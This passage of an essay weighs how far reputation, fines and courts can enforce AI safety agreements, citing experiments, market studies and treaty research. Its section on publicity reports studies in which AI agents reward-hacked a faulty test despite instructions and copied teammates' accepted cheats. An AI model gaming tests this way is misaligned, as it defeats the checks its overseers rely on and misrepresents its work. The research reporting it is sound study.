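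The chance to gossip raised contributions and earnings. The chance to punish raised contributions only in the last two rounds, and lowered earnings overall. People who had been able to gossip were also more trusting and trustworthy in a later game that did not allow it. These results are encouraging for policies that rely on reputation, such as protecting employees who report a breach to customers or regulators. But writing a note in a laboratory is easy and safe, whereas an engineer who accuses an employer may lose their career.

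Results from repeated prisoner's dilemmas are similar. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that when players could also pay to punish a partner, cooperation increased but average payoffs did not, and the people who earned the most were those who cooperated and never punished. This is an example of second-order free-riding. Policymakers who count on companies to penalize a rival would therefore do well to reimburse the companies that act or to choose penalties that benefit them.

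A government could also impose a fine, hoping it works alongside reputation, but people's response to a fine seems to depend partly on where it came from. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had groups play a prisoner's dilemma and then vote on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperator. The fine made mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a single round, but mutual cheating was still an equilibrium too. Dal Bó and Fréchette count 424 participants in the first part of the experiment.

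People who vote for a fine may already be more cooperative, so simply comparing groups with and without one would mislead. To avoid this problem, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had a computer decide at random whether to honor the vote or to ignore it and pick the rule itself. Among people who had voted the same way, the fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

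The payoffs were identical, so the size of the fine cannot explain the difference. The vote may have reassured people that others intended to cooperate, or made them feel more bound by the result. Either way, a regulator who estimated a penalty's effect from an industry that had asked for it would probably overestimate the effect of imposing it on an industry that had not. Conversely, a pilot scheme forced on unwilling companies could understate what a negotiated one would achieve.

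Enforcement can also interfere with trust. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) studied contracts in which one party must decide whether to enter without knowing whether the other will perform. They predicted that people would perform more often under weak or strong enforcement than under intermediate enforcement, and found some support for this in the laboratory.

For example, suppose a customer gains 1 point if a firm honors a contract and loses 1 if the firm breaches it, but still gains 1 after a breach if a court steps in. The firm earns 1 if it honors the contract. If it breaches, it earns 3 when the court doesn't step in and nothing when it does.

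- If the court acts 10 percent of the time, a customer loses by dealing with a known cheat and has to choose carefully. Honest firms get the business.
- If it acts 60 percent of the time, even a customer of a known cheat expects to gain 0.2 points, so nobody needs to check records. The firm expects 1.2 points from a breach and 1 from performing, so it breaches.
- If it acts 90 percent of the time, a breach brings the firm only 0.3 points, and every firm performs.

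In the middle case, the law protects customers just enough that they stop caring about reputation, but does not deter the firm. A modest fine for AI developers might have the same effect if it came with insurance that covered most of a customer's losses. The experiment is evidence against assuming that the effects of a fine and of reputation add up, but it does not show where the middle range would lie for any real industry.

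### AI agents with records, partners and contracts

AI agents increasingly act for people and companies, and researchers have begun to run similar experiments on them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among the same language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The four games included a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs that A and B faced. The researchers instructed each model to maximize its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

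In the repeated version, two or three models played together for an uncertain number of rounds, with a δ of 0.8. In the reputation versions, each model met new partners every round and saw a record of their recent actions. One kind of record covered only the partner's own encounters, while a fuller kind also showed how the partner's previous partners had behaved. Another arrangement let the models vote on a mediator to play for them, and a further one let them vote on a contract that transferred points between players depending on their actions.

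Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, the fuller records, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, and showed a slightly weaker result for the simpler records. Constant cheating remains an equilibrium in every case. The table gives average welfare, scaled from 0 percent when everyone cheats to 100 percent when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common. The researchers could not run this simulation for the reputation versions.

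| Arrangement | Average welfare | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Fuller record | 23% | – |
| Simple record | 32% | – |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation therefore produced less than a third of the possible gains from cooperation, while repetition produced more than half. The gap between the two kinds of record is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so it is weak evidence that more detailed records do harm.

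The models' behavior toward one another helps explain why records had so little effect. The models did punish bad records: when a partner had just cheated someone else, they cheated that partner 80 to 100 percent of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Players have little to lose from a bad record if a good one brings them little benefit.

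In the reputation games, 58 percent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended or would do. Cooperation was also somewhat higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts, which suggests that the models were not weighing future losses correctly. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting one another's histories. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's rules of judgment address this problem, and a version of the game that supplied such a rule might do much better. Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these designs, not to reputation or contracts in general.

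The success of contracts in this experiment is useful to anyone drafting an agreement, but these contracts are sanctions that the players agree to and the game imposes automatically. Rival laboratories that signed a similar contract would still need a court, an escrow agent or some other body to make the loser pay.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models would spend their own resources to discipline others. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game in which each could contribute up to 20 tokens to a common fund. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. Before each round, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish each other. A reward took one token from the giver and gave one to the recipient, while a punishment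 took one from the punisher and three from the target.

Llama 3.3, a model without special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 in the human experiment that the study was based on. It joined the group with sanctions almost every time. Models trained to reason contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and contributed five or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. This contrast may not hold for current systems, because all of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran two of the reasoning models only once. In *CoopEval*, recent models without reasoning also cheated when nothing supported cooperation.

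People and models also differed in how they enforced contributions. The humans punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Groups that rely on rewards can cooperate well, as Llama's did, but a free-rider in them loses at most a reward. Companies that deploy agents to monitor an agreement should not assume that the agents will punish violations just because they can.

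### When publicity spreads the breach

People who learn about a breach may copy it instead of treating the offender worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Even so, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Ninety-four percent of those who saw that a cheat had passed the automatic check cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

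Exposing the cheat as a violation reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had received a penalty. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. Acceptance may have signaled that the rule did not really apply, and the record contained working code that showed how to pass. A published account of how an AI developer evaded a safety test could have both effects on its rivals, particularly if the developer kept the customers it had won.

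The timing of a warning made a large difference. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that nobody had yet graded, 20 percent of its teammates cheated. When the cheat was already on record as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning. In networks of 256 agents, each of whom saw the work of six neighbors, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30 percent of agents were cheating if honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent if they posted warnings. An inspector who reports a suspected breach before the offender profits from it may therefore do more good than one who produces a fuller report a year later.

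Cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. But in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Not every model imitated its teammates, either. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

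These agents had no reputation to protect, because nobody would later use their past behavior to decide whether to work with them. The experiments therefore measure a side effect of disclosure, which a real reputational cost might outweigh. To limit that side effect, a regulator could publish the finding and the penalty together and leave out technical details that would help others repeat the breach.

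### From the laboratory to companies and states

These experiments are valuable because they isolate causes. When people who voted the same way respond differently to the same fine, or when identical models ignore a cheat in one setting and copy it in another, the written rule cannot be what determines the response. The percentages are much less likely to hold outside the laboratory. Participants risked a few dollars, knew δ exactly and usually could not talk, whereas a developer might gain billions from a breach and can only guess how long the competition will last. If Fudenberg and Wolitzky are right that punishment by outsiders weakens as the temptation to cheat grows, small-stakes games probably overstate how strong that punishment would be. But companies can also negotiate, hire investigators and write contracts, which could make cooperation easier for them than for strangers in a laboratory.

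It is also unclear whether governments and AI companies are more like experienced participants or beginners. δ barely affected participants' choices in their first game, and they learned to respond to it over a dozen or more games. Governments and AI companies have long experience of treaties and commercial partnerships, but almost none of agreements to restrain frontier AI, and they may not get as many attempts as the participants did. Cooperation also depends on who takes part. Bigoni and colleagues (2013) found that university staff cooperated less than students in a similar game, and neither group resembles a board answering to shareholders or a cabinet facing an election.

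Language models are poor stand-ins for such decision-makers. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a single sentence about how the system accepted work, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without reading it. Results can also reverse from one model to another. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had models play a user, a developer and a regulator. Showing users the regulator's reputation in one-round games led to trust and safe development when all three were GPT-4o, but to low trust when they were Mistral Large. An analyst therefore could not have relied on tests of one model to predict the other's behavior, let alone that of human users.

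The same results are more direct evidence about AI agents themselves. If companies let agents choose suppliers or check compliance, the agents' responses become part of the reputational cost that other firms face. The models in *CoopEval* tended to treat a clean record no better than a blank one. A purchasing agent that did the same would give suppliers little reason to earn a clean record.

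## Evidence from markets and corporate misconduct

When investors learn of a company's misconduct, they lower their estimate of its future profits and its share price falls. The fall is a rough measure of what the company loses when its misconduct comes to light. Part of it reflects expected fines and lawsuits, so economists estimate the reputational loss by subtracting these and other identifiable losses from the total.

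### Separating reputation from fines

This method, known as an event study, starts with an estimate of how the share price would have moved without the news. Suppose a company's shares usually rise and fall in line with the market. If the market rises by 1 percent on the day of the news and the company's shares fall by 7 percent, the news probably caused a fall of about 8 percent, or $80 million for a company worth $1 billion.

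Estimating the reputational loss from accounting fraud requires a further step, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, give the example of a company with $100 of assets on its books, which investors value at one and a half times that, or $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, the company's value rises to $165. Once the truth comes out, it would return to $150 even if nobody minded the deception. Suppose it falls to $115 instead, and investors expect $5 in fines and damages. Of the $50 total loss, $15 corrects the false accounts and $5 covers the legal penalties. The remaining $30 is the estimated reputational loss.

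Karpoff and colleagues studied all 585 enforcement actions that US federal authorities began for false accounting between 1978 and 2002. They had enough data on 384 of the companies to break down the loss, which came to $152.5 billion.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Settlements of shareholder lawsuits | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of false accounts | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
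| Reputational loss | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

The paper gives 5.5 percent for settlements, but its dollar figures imply 5.6. The reputational loss was about seven and a half times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties, and $2.71 from the damage to its reputation.

The estimate is a residual, so it includes anything the researchers could not subtract. Karpoff and colleagues count managers' time spent on an investigation and the expense of new financial controls as reputational losses, although a company would bear both even if nobody treated it differently. Other limitations make the estimate too low. For example, 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange during the process, and the study could not count losses after their shares stopped trading. Even if the correction for false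 accounts were 50% larger, the reputational loss would still be more than five times the legal penalties.

Reputational losses varied widely around the average. For 78 of the 384 companies, about a fifth, the calculation left no reputational loss. Reputation tended to account for more of the loss at companies that did research, owned many intangible assets or had large debts. Such companies depend heavily on trust, because contracts can't easily cover every promise they make. Leading AI developers do a great deal of research and need enormous amounts of outside capital, so they could probably expect a severe reaction if they deceived their investors.

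Even a severe reaction deters fraud only if detection is likely enough. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly estimate the chance of getting caught at 40 percent, because there were about 40 percent as many enforcement actions as companies that corrected their accounts. At that rate, the expected loss in penalties and reputation is $1.23 for each dollar of falsely inflated value, but at 10 percent it would be 31 cents. These losses also fall on shareholders, who may have had no part in the fraud.

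### Whether the victims do business with the offender

Polluters seem to lose little beyond their legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' losses in share value were about as large as their legal penalties, and that bigger penalties went with bigger losses. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation lowered share values by 1.69 percent on average. After the researchers subtracted legal penalties and left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

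Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the original data and then with newer data, and found no significant reputational loss on average in either period. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to company value, so the main deterrent had probably weakened. Flammer (2013) found that share prices fall on news of environmentally harmful behavior. The two results are compatible because investors who care only about fines would also sell their shares.

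British financial regulation provides a cleaner test than American investigations, which can produce years of announcements, leaving researchers to add up the reactions to each. Until about 2011, British regulators normally said nothing until they had finished an investigation, and then published the finding and the penalty together. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare in Britain. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 cases and removed those that concerned individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked, or coincided with other news. They measured how far share prices moved over three days for the remaining 40.

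| | All 40 cases | 26 cases that harmed customers or investors | 14 cases that harmed third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 1.41% | 2.31% | none |

The cases in the middle column included sales of unsuitable mortgage products, misleading advertisements and late announcements to investors. Third-party cases included weak controls on money laundering and failures to report transactions. The small rise in share values after third-party cases was not statistically significant. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines alone and about five times the fines and compensation together, although the paper's conclusion gives the second figure as nine.

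With only 14 cases, the results vary too much to rule out a reputational loss of nearly 2 percent of a company's value. Half of the cases were failures to report transactions, which investors may have seen as paperwork. But regulators do not seem to have considered the third-party cases trivial, since the fines were larger relative to the companies' value than in the other cases. The pollution studies, which cover many more cases, also found little evidence of a reputational loss.

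The likely explanation is self-interest. A bank that sells one customer an unsuitable product may do the same to the next, so other customers have reason to leave or demand better terms. But a bank that fails to stop money laundering may still serve its own customers well. Companies seem to understand this. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues found in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility* that companies exposed for serious environmental or social misconduct try harder to improve their reputations, but typically not in ways that benefit the people they harmed. They aim these efforts at consumers, whatever the violation was. Share prices rise when the efforts benefit customers or shareholders, but not when they benefit other groups.

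This is a serious problem for an AI safety agreement that relies on customers and investors to punish a breach. As in the model of media coverage, customers have little selfish reason to leave a developer whose product endangers only other people. The evidence from pollution suggests that such a breach would damage a developer's reputation much less than a leak of customers' data would, even though the breach could do far more harm.

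The comparison is imperfect. These companies broke regulations, whereas a developer that violated a voluntary agreement would be breaking its word, and investors might conclude that its managers would deceive them too. Employees may care more about strangers' safety than customers do, and a large enough disaster would hurt everyone. None of the studies measures how strong these effects would be.

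Fines can deter harm to third parties where reputation does not. A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that regulators should set much higher penalties for such misconduct. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Most of that effect came from other plants, which had learned that the regulator was willing to act. The regulator's reputation deterred them, much as the chain store's reputation for fighting deters competitors.

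### What happens when buyers learn more

Online marketplaces show how individual customers respond to a bad report, which share prices reveal only indirectly. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers on eBay. A seller's sales grew by about 5 percent a week before its first negative rating and shrank by about 8 percent a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 122 after four weeks of growth, or 72 after four weeks of decline.

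Later negative ratings did much less damage than the first, though each recorded a bad transaction under the same rules. This fits the theory of types, in which a breach matters most when it changes what people believe. Negative ratings also arrived about 25 percent faster after the first one. Sellers may have taken less care once they had lost a clean record, in which case a public rating system can give sellers it has already exposed less reason to behave well. Some sellers may instead have become careless for other reasons, which would explain both the ratings and the fall in sales.

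eBay's rules affected whether buyers reported bad transactions. Sellers could originally rate buyers too, and some answered a negative rating with one of their own, so buyers who feared retaliation had a reason not to report. In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers became more satisfied afterwards, while sellers left the market no faster than before. They inferred that existing sellers had started to behave better. The reform made honest reports safer without setting a penalty for bad service. Researchers who run laboratory markets with seller records assume that such reports already exist.

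A similar protection could matter in AI, where a customer or outside tester may depend on the developer for continued access to its models. If the developer can cut off a critic, the public record will probably make its conduct look better than it is.

Restaurant hygiene grades were long a favorite example of disclosure that works. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. On that account, the grades changed customers' choices, which led restaurants to become cleaner.

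Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

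The criticism concerns illness and doesn't settle whether diners paid attention to the grades. Higher inspection scores are weak evidence of safer food, since inspectors may become more generous when a few points can hurt a business. A reputational cost tied to a score gives companies a reason to improve the score, but its effect on safety depends on how well the score measures danger. Tests of AI models may measure danger less well than kitchen inspections do.

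### Pledges and boycotts without a regulator

Responsible Care may be the closest corporate parallel to a voluntary AI safety agreement. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted this program after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and community safety. In its early years, the program had no outside audits and no explicit sanctions for members that broke the codes.

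King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public data on toxic emissions to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. They also tended to be dirtier to begin with, which suggests that some joined more for the program's reputation than to be held to its standards.

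The theory predicts much of this. Outsiders could see which companies had joined but not easily which were complying, so a company got the same credit for membership whether or not it complied. Most of the harm also fell on neighbors rather than customers. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison cannot establish that membership itself slowed their progress, but it does undermine the idea that a public pledge and the threat of embarrassment are enough to make an industry improve.

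Supporters of private enforcement also cite the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century through agents overseas. An agent could easily steal from a distant merchant. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the traders solved this problem with a collective boycott. They shared news about agents, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated any other member.

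In Greif's account, merchants had a selfish reason to join the boycott. Suppose an agent can steal $10 in a year, after which nobody hires the agent again, and that δ is 0.8. An agent with a clean record who can always find work stays honest for $2 a year, because the stream of wages is then worth $10. Suppose one merchant instead hires a known cheat, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that the merchant will no longer need an agent. Because nobody else would hire the cheat, the cheat's future wages are less certain, and the merchant would have to pay $3.60 a year to keep the cheat honest. An agent with a clean record is therefore cheaper. Each merchant's refusal to hire cheats gives the others more reason to refuse, which avoids second-order free-riding.

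Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that the documents contain little evidence that the Maghribi traders formed a closed coalition that boycotted cheats. They also argue that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements and did business with outsiders. Greif replied the same year, in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?*, that the law had played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and agents, citing counts of the surviving documents and particular cases.

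Counting boycotts and lawsuits can't easily settle the dispute, because traders would rarely have had to carry out an effective threat of either. The dispute alone makes the Maghribi traders a doubtful precedent for an agreement without legal support. Even on Greif's account, the traders wrote to one another constantly and each benefited from having honest agents. Rival AI developers share much less information and may gain when an accusation damages a competitor's reputation, whether or not it is true.

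### Courts and regulators as sources of information

Courts might have helped the traders' reputations work instead of replacing them. Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, argues that the modern legal system influences behavior by producing information. This may be the best argument that policy can create reputational costs, because it explains how the state can do so without ordering anyone to respond.

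Shapira developed the argument in *Law and Reputation* (2020), partly in answer to the law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell. They had argued that manufacturers would invest in safety to protect their reputations even without the threat of lawsuits. Where that incentive is strong, they thought, lawsuits add too little deterrence to justify their expense. Shapira replies that this treats reputation as if it worked independently of the law. Customers often hear only an accusation and a denial, but a court can require a company to hand over internal documents and its managers to testify under oath, and journalists can report what emerges. According to *How the Legal System Affects Reputation* (2020), legal proceedings also make existing information more prominent and credible. Shapira therefore warns in *Law and Reputation* that cutting back lawsuits or regulation could make other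 sanctions more expensive to apply.

The British evidence supports this. In those 40 cases, the public usually first learned of the misconduct from the regulator's statement, and companies that had harmed customers or investors lost 2.31 percent of their value beyond what they had to pay. Without the investigation, many of them might have lost nothing. The American fraud cases support it less clearly. Companies lost an average of 9.6 percent of their value when regulators first announced an enforcement action, but they had already lost about 25 percent when earlier news prompted the investigation. The law may also have helped bring out that earlier news, since it requires companies to keep accurate accounts.

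*How the Legal System Affects Reputation* overstates the law's influence when it concludes that "the law dictates the market reaction". *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* finds that a judge's harsh criticism does not necessarily hurt a company's reputation. British regulators published all their cases in the same way, but investors hardly reacted to those in which the victims were third parties. In the study of these British cases, the type of victim explained about 20 percent of the variation in reputational losses. Adding the size of the penalty, the company's size and sector, and whether the case came after the 2007 financial crisis raised this to 56 percent. A regulator with the same information could have made a useful forecast of the reputational loss, but with less certainty than it has about the amount of a fine.

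The forecast might also be less accurate for new cases than for those used to produce it. The apparent effect of the financial crisis came largely from three small companies. The paper also cites a larger study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

### How a fine changes what a breach reveals

Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that changing the fine for breaking a rule also changes the reputational loss. If a company breaks the rule despite a heavy fine, people may infer that it finds good behavior unusually hard. But a heavy fine also makes bad companies comply, so compliance no longer proves that a company is good. Iacobucci therefore objects to some scholars' suggestion that legislators reduce fines where the reputational loss is already large.

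In Iacobucci's model, good companies can comply more cheaply than bad ones. Suppose the two types are equally common, and complying costs a good company 9 points and a bad one 15. Everyone sees who complied. Later, a company earns 10 points if people believe it is good, 2 if they believe it is bad, and 6 if they cannot tell. The expected fine is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it.

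| Expected fine | Who complies | Largest reputational cost of not complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 4 |
| 6 | Only good companies | 8 |
| 12 | Everyone | 4 |

With no fine, even good companies break the rule, so breaking it reveals little. With a fine of 6, good companies comply and bad ones don't, so a company that breaks the rule loses the full difference between a good reputation and a bad one. With a fine of 12, bad companies comply too, so good companies can no longer prove they are better by complying.

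Abolishing the fine in the middle row would halve the reputational cost of 8, and every company would stop complying. A legislator who saw that reputational cost and decided the fine was unnecessary would be making the error that Lucas criticized. It is also hard to predict whether a fine will raise or lower the reputational cost. Iacobucci shows that if companies' compliance costs follow a bell curve, a rising fine first lowers the reputational cost and then raises it.

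The model may help explain why Armour and colleagues found no link between the size of a penalty and the reputational loss that followed. Iacobucci adds that they measured the penalties companies paid, but how much a breach reveals about a company depends on the penalty it expected when it decided to break the rule.

Iacobucci also gives a reason to spend money on detection instead of relying on rare but enormous fines. In theory, a fine of $100 million with a 10 percent chance of detection deters about as well as one of $11 million with a 90 percent chance. But the two affect reputation very differently if the public learns of a breach only when an authority punishes it. Suppose half of all companies are good and always comply, while the rest never do. If inspectors catch 10 percent of breaches, the chance that a company without a penalty is good is only 53 percent, so a customer learns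 almost nothing from a clean record. If they catch 90 percent, that chance rises to 91 percent, and customers have good reason to prefer companies with clean records.

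## Evidence from treaties and relations between states

States keep most of the treaties they sign, even though no world police force can compel a powerful state to do so, and many scholars credit reputation. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2005) argues that a state known for keeping its promises can get more in return for the next one, so it has a reason to comply even when it would gain from a breach. He is responding to Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who accept that reputation can support deals between two states but doubt that it does much for treaties with many members.

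In Guzman's model, other states know what it costs a government to comply, and they expect a state with a good reputation to comply at a higher cost than a state with a bad one, for example up to 10 points instead of 4. A state's reputation changes only when it does something other states did not expect.

| Cost of complying | State with a good reputation | State with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
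| 2 points | A breach harms its reputation | A breach harms its reputation |
| 7 points | A breach harms its reputation | Compliance improves its reputation |
| 15 points | Compliance improves its reputation | Compliance improves its reputation |

At a cost of 15 points, everyone expects a breach, so a breach does not damage the state's reputation. Guzman's example is a state that neglects an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its officials. In this model, the reputational cost disappears just when the temptation to cheat is greatest. Guzman accepts that stronger interests can outweigh reputation, and claims only that reputation can change a close decision.

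### One state, several reputations

Downs and Jones think in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that the reputational cost is usually smaller than this because a state has many reputations. The burden of keeping an agreement varies over time, and states first break the agreements they value least. A breach should therefore worry another partner only if its own agreement with the state is subject to the same pressures and the state values that agreement no more than the one it broke.

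Suppose a state gains 3 points a year from a fishing treaty and 20 from an alliance, and a recession means it must give up 5 points to keep each one. It drops the fishing treaty and keeps the alliance, and its allies have no reason to be alarmed. If a deeper crisis made it abandon the alliance, its fishing partners would be right to expect it to drop their treaty too. Downs and Jones cite the United States, which was behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills. Officials at each organization cared about the payments it owed them, not its average record.

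On this account, reputation helps powerful states most, whose partners value the relationship highly, and weak states least. It also supports trade and security agreements better than agreements on the environment or human rights.

Guzman replies that separate reputations can strengthen a treaty. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each broken trade promise does more damage, and a state that wants future trade deals has more reason to be careful. But separate reputations weaken treaties in fields where a state wants little from others. Governments have almost no record of keeping or breaking AI agreements, so it is unclear which of their existing reputations would apply. Downs and Jones expect new states to take particular care because they have not yet built separate records, and governments might be similarly careful with their first AI treaties. This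 extra care would fade as their records grew.

Downs and Jones also distinguish retaliation by the victims of a breach from a loss of trust among everyone else. Researchers who confuse the two may recommend the wrong policy. For example, publicizing breaches more widely will do little good if only the victims would respond, because they already know.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that this approach leaves out part of the reputational cost, because other states may see a violator as a security threat as well as exclude it from future treaties. States that feared for their safety would have a reason to respond even if they had no interest in the broken treaty.

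### Governments that will not be there to pay

A state may last for centuries, but the government deciding whether to break a treaty may have only two years left in office. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, argues that this makes reputation a weaker restraint than most theories assume. Suppose a breach gains the state 3 points now and loses it 1 point in every later year, with a discount factor δ of 0.9. The state's discounted losses total 9 points, but a government that cares only about its two remaining years counts just 1.71 of them, so it breaks the treaty.

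A government's concern for the future also changes while it is in power. A president may worry more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than in an election year, and a dictator facing a revolt may not worry about it at all. Brewster concludes that reputation is "not a constant that we can add or subtract" when working out what a state will do.

How much a breach damages a state's reputation also depends on whom other states blame. An election may repair most of the damage if they blame the current leaders, but repair takes longer if they blame the voters. If they blame the constitution, perhaps because it lets presidents ignore treaties, no single government can do much about the country's reputation, so each has little reason to protect it. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Leaving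 was legal, but a government that dealt with the United States throughout this period would have learned to consider who was likely to win the next US election.

Groups within a country may not protect its reputation. Phelan (2009), in *State Reputation as a Public Good*, points out that they all benefit from its good reputation, so each would prefer that others make the sacrifices needed to keep it. For example, a steel company gains the whole benefit of an illegal tariff on foreign steel but bears only a small part of the reputational cost.

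Expelling a member can also hurt those who remain, as it could in an AI agreement. Brewster doubts that members of the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, would have expelled a state for missing its emissions target, because expelling it would have been worse for the climate than the missed target. The same applies to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Brewster's broadest criticism is that reputation can explain almost anything after the event. In 2002, the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke the rules of the World Trade Organization. Guzman's theory is consistent with a large loss of reputation if other governments saw the tariffs as contempt for treaties in general, and with a tiny loss if they saw only a concession to a politically sensitive industry. The outcome is better evidence for authorized retaliation than for reputation, because the United States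 lifted the tariffs in December 2003, after the organization had ruled against them and the European Union had threatened to tax American goods in return.

### Lenders and governments that default

Brewster's criticism has less force for government debt, because researchers can count the loans. Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, used archives in nine countries to study how investors treated governments over three centuries. Investors were wary of first-time borrowers and gave them better terms as they built a record of repayment. A government's reputation changed when it acted against investors' expectations. It improved if the government repaid during a depression, when investors expected a default, and suffered most if the government defaulted in good times.

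Tomz also tested other explanations of why governments repay, and found little evidence that creditors forced them to by threatening military action, restricting trade or agreeing among themselves to refuse new loans. Each lender seems to have judged the borrower for itself, and such judgments make a reputational cost endogenous.

Economists have doubted that such a cost could be large enough to support lending. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, explain that a country that can save abroad whatever its record needs lenders only temporarily. It can default, save the money it would have repaid, and draw on those savings in bad years. Reputation can support lending again if a default also damages the country's other relationships. Downs and Jones's question therefore matters for debt too, because a default that damages only a country's reputation as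 a borrower may do little harm if the country has good savings.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025), which tracks 54,881 loans and bonds that public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies used to borrow from private foreign creditors between 1970 and 2020. After a default, the median wait to borrow again was nine months, and about two-thirds of defaulters borrowed again within a year. Earlier studies estimated that a defaulting country typically could not borrow for three to seven years, but they used totals rather than individual loans, and in totals, repayments to old lenders can hide loans from new ones.

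Governments that defaulted still found it harder to borrow. More than half of a country's private foreign creditors never lent to it again after a default. New credit fell by 53 percent on average and by about 90 percent in the fourth year, and took more than a decade to recover fully. Much of the new lending came from creditors that specialize in countries in trouble. The estimates account for many differences between countries, but governments usually default during economic crises, and a crisis alone could deter lenders.

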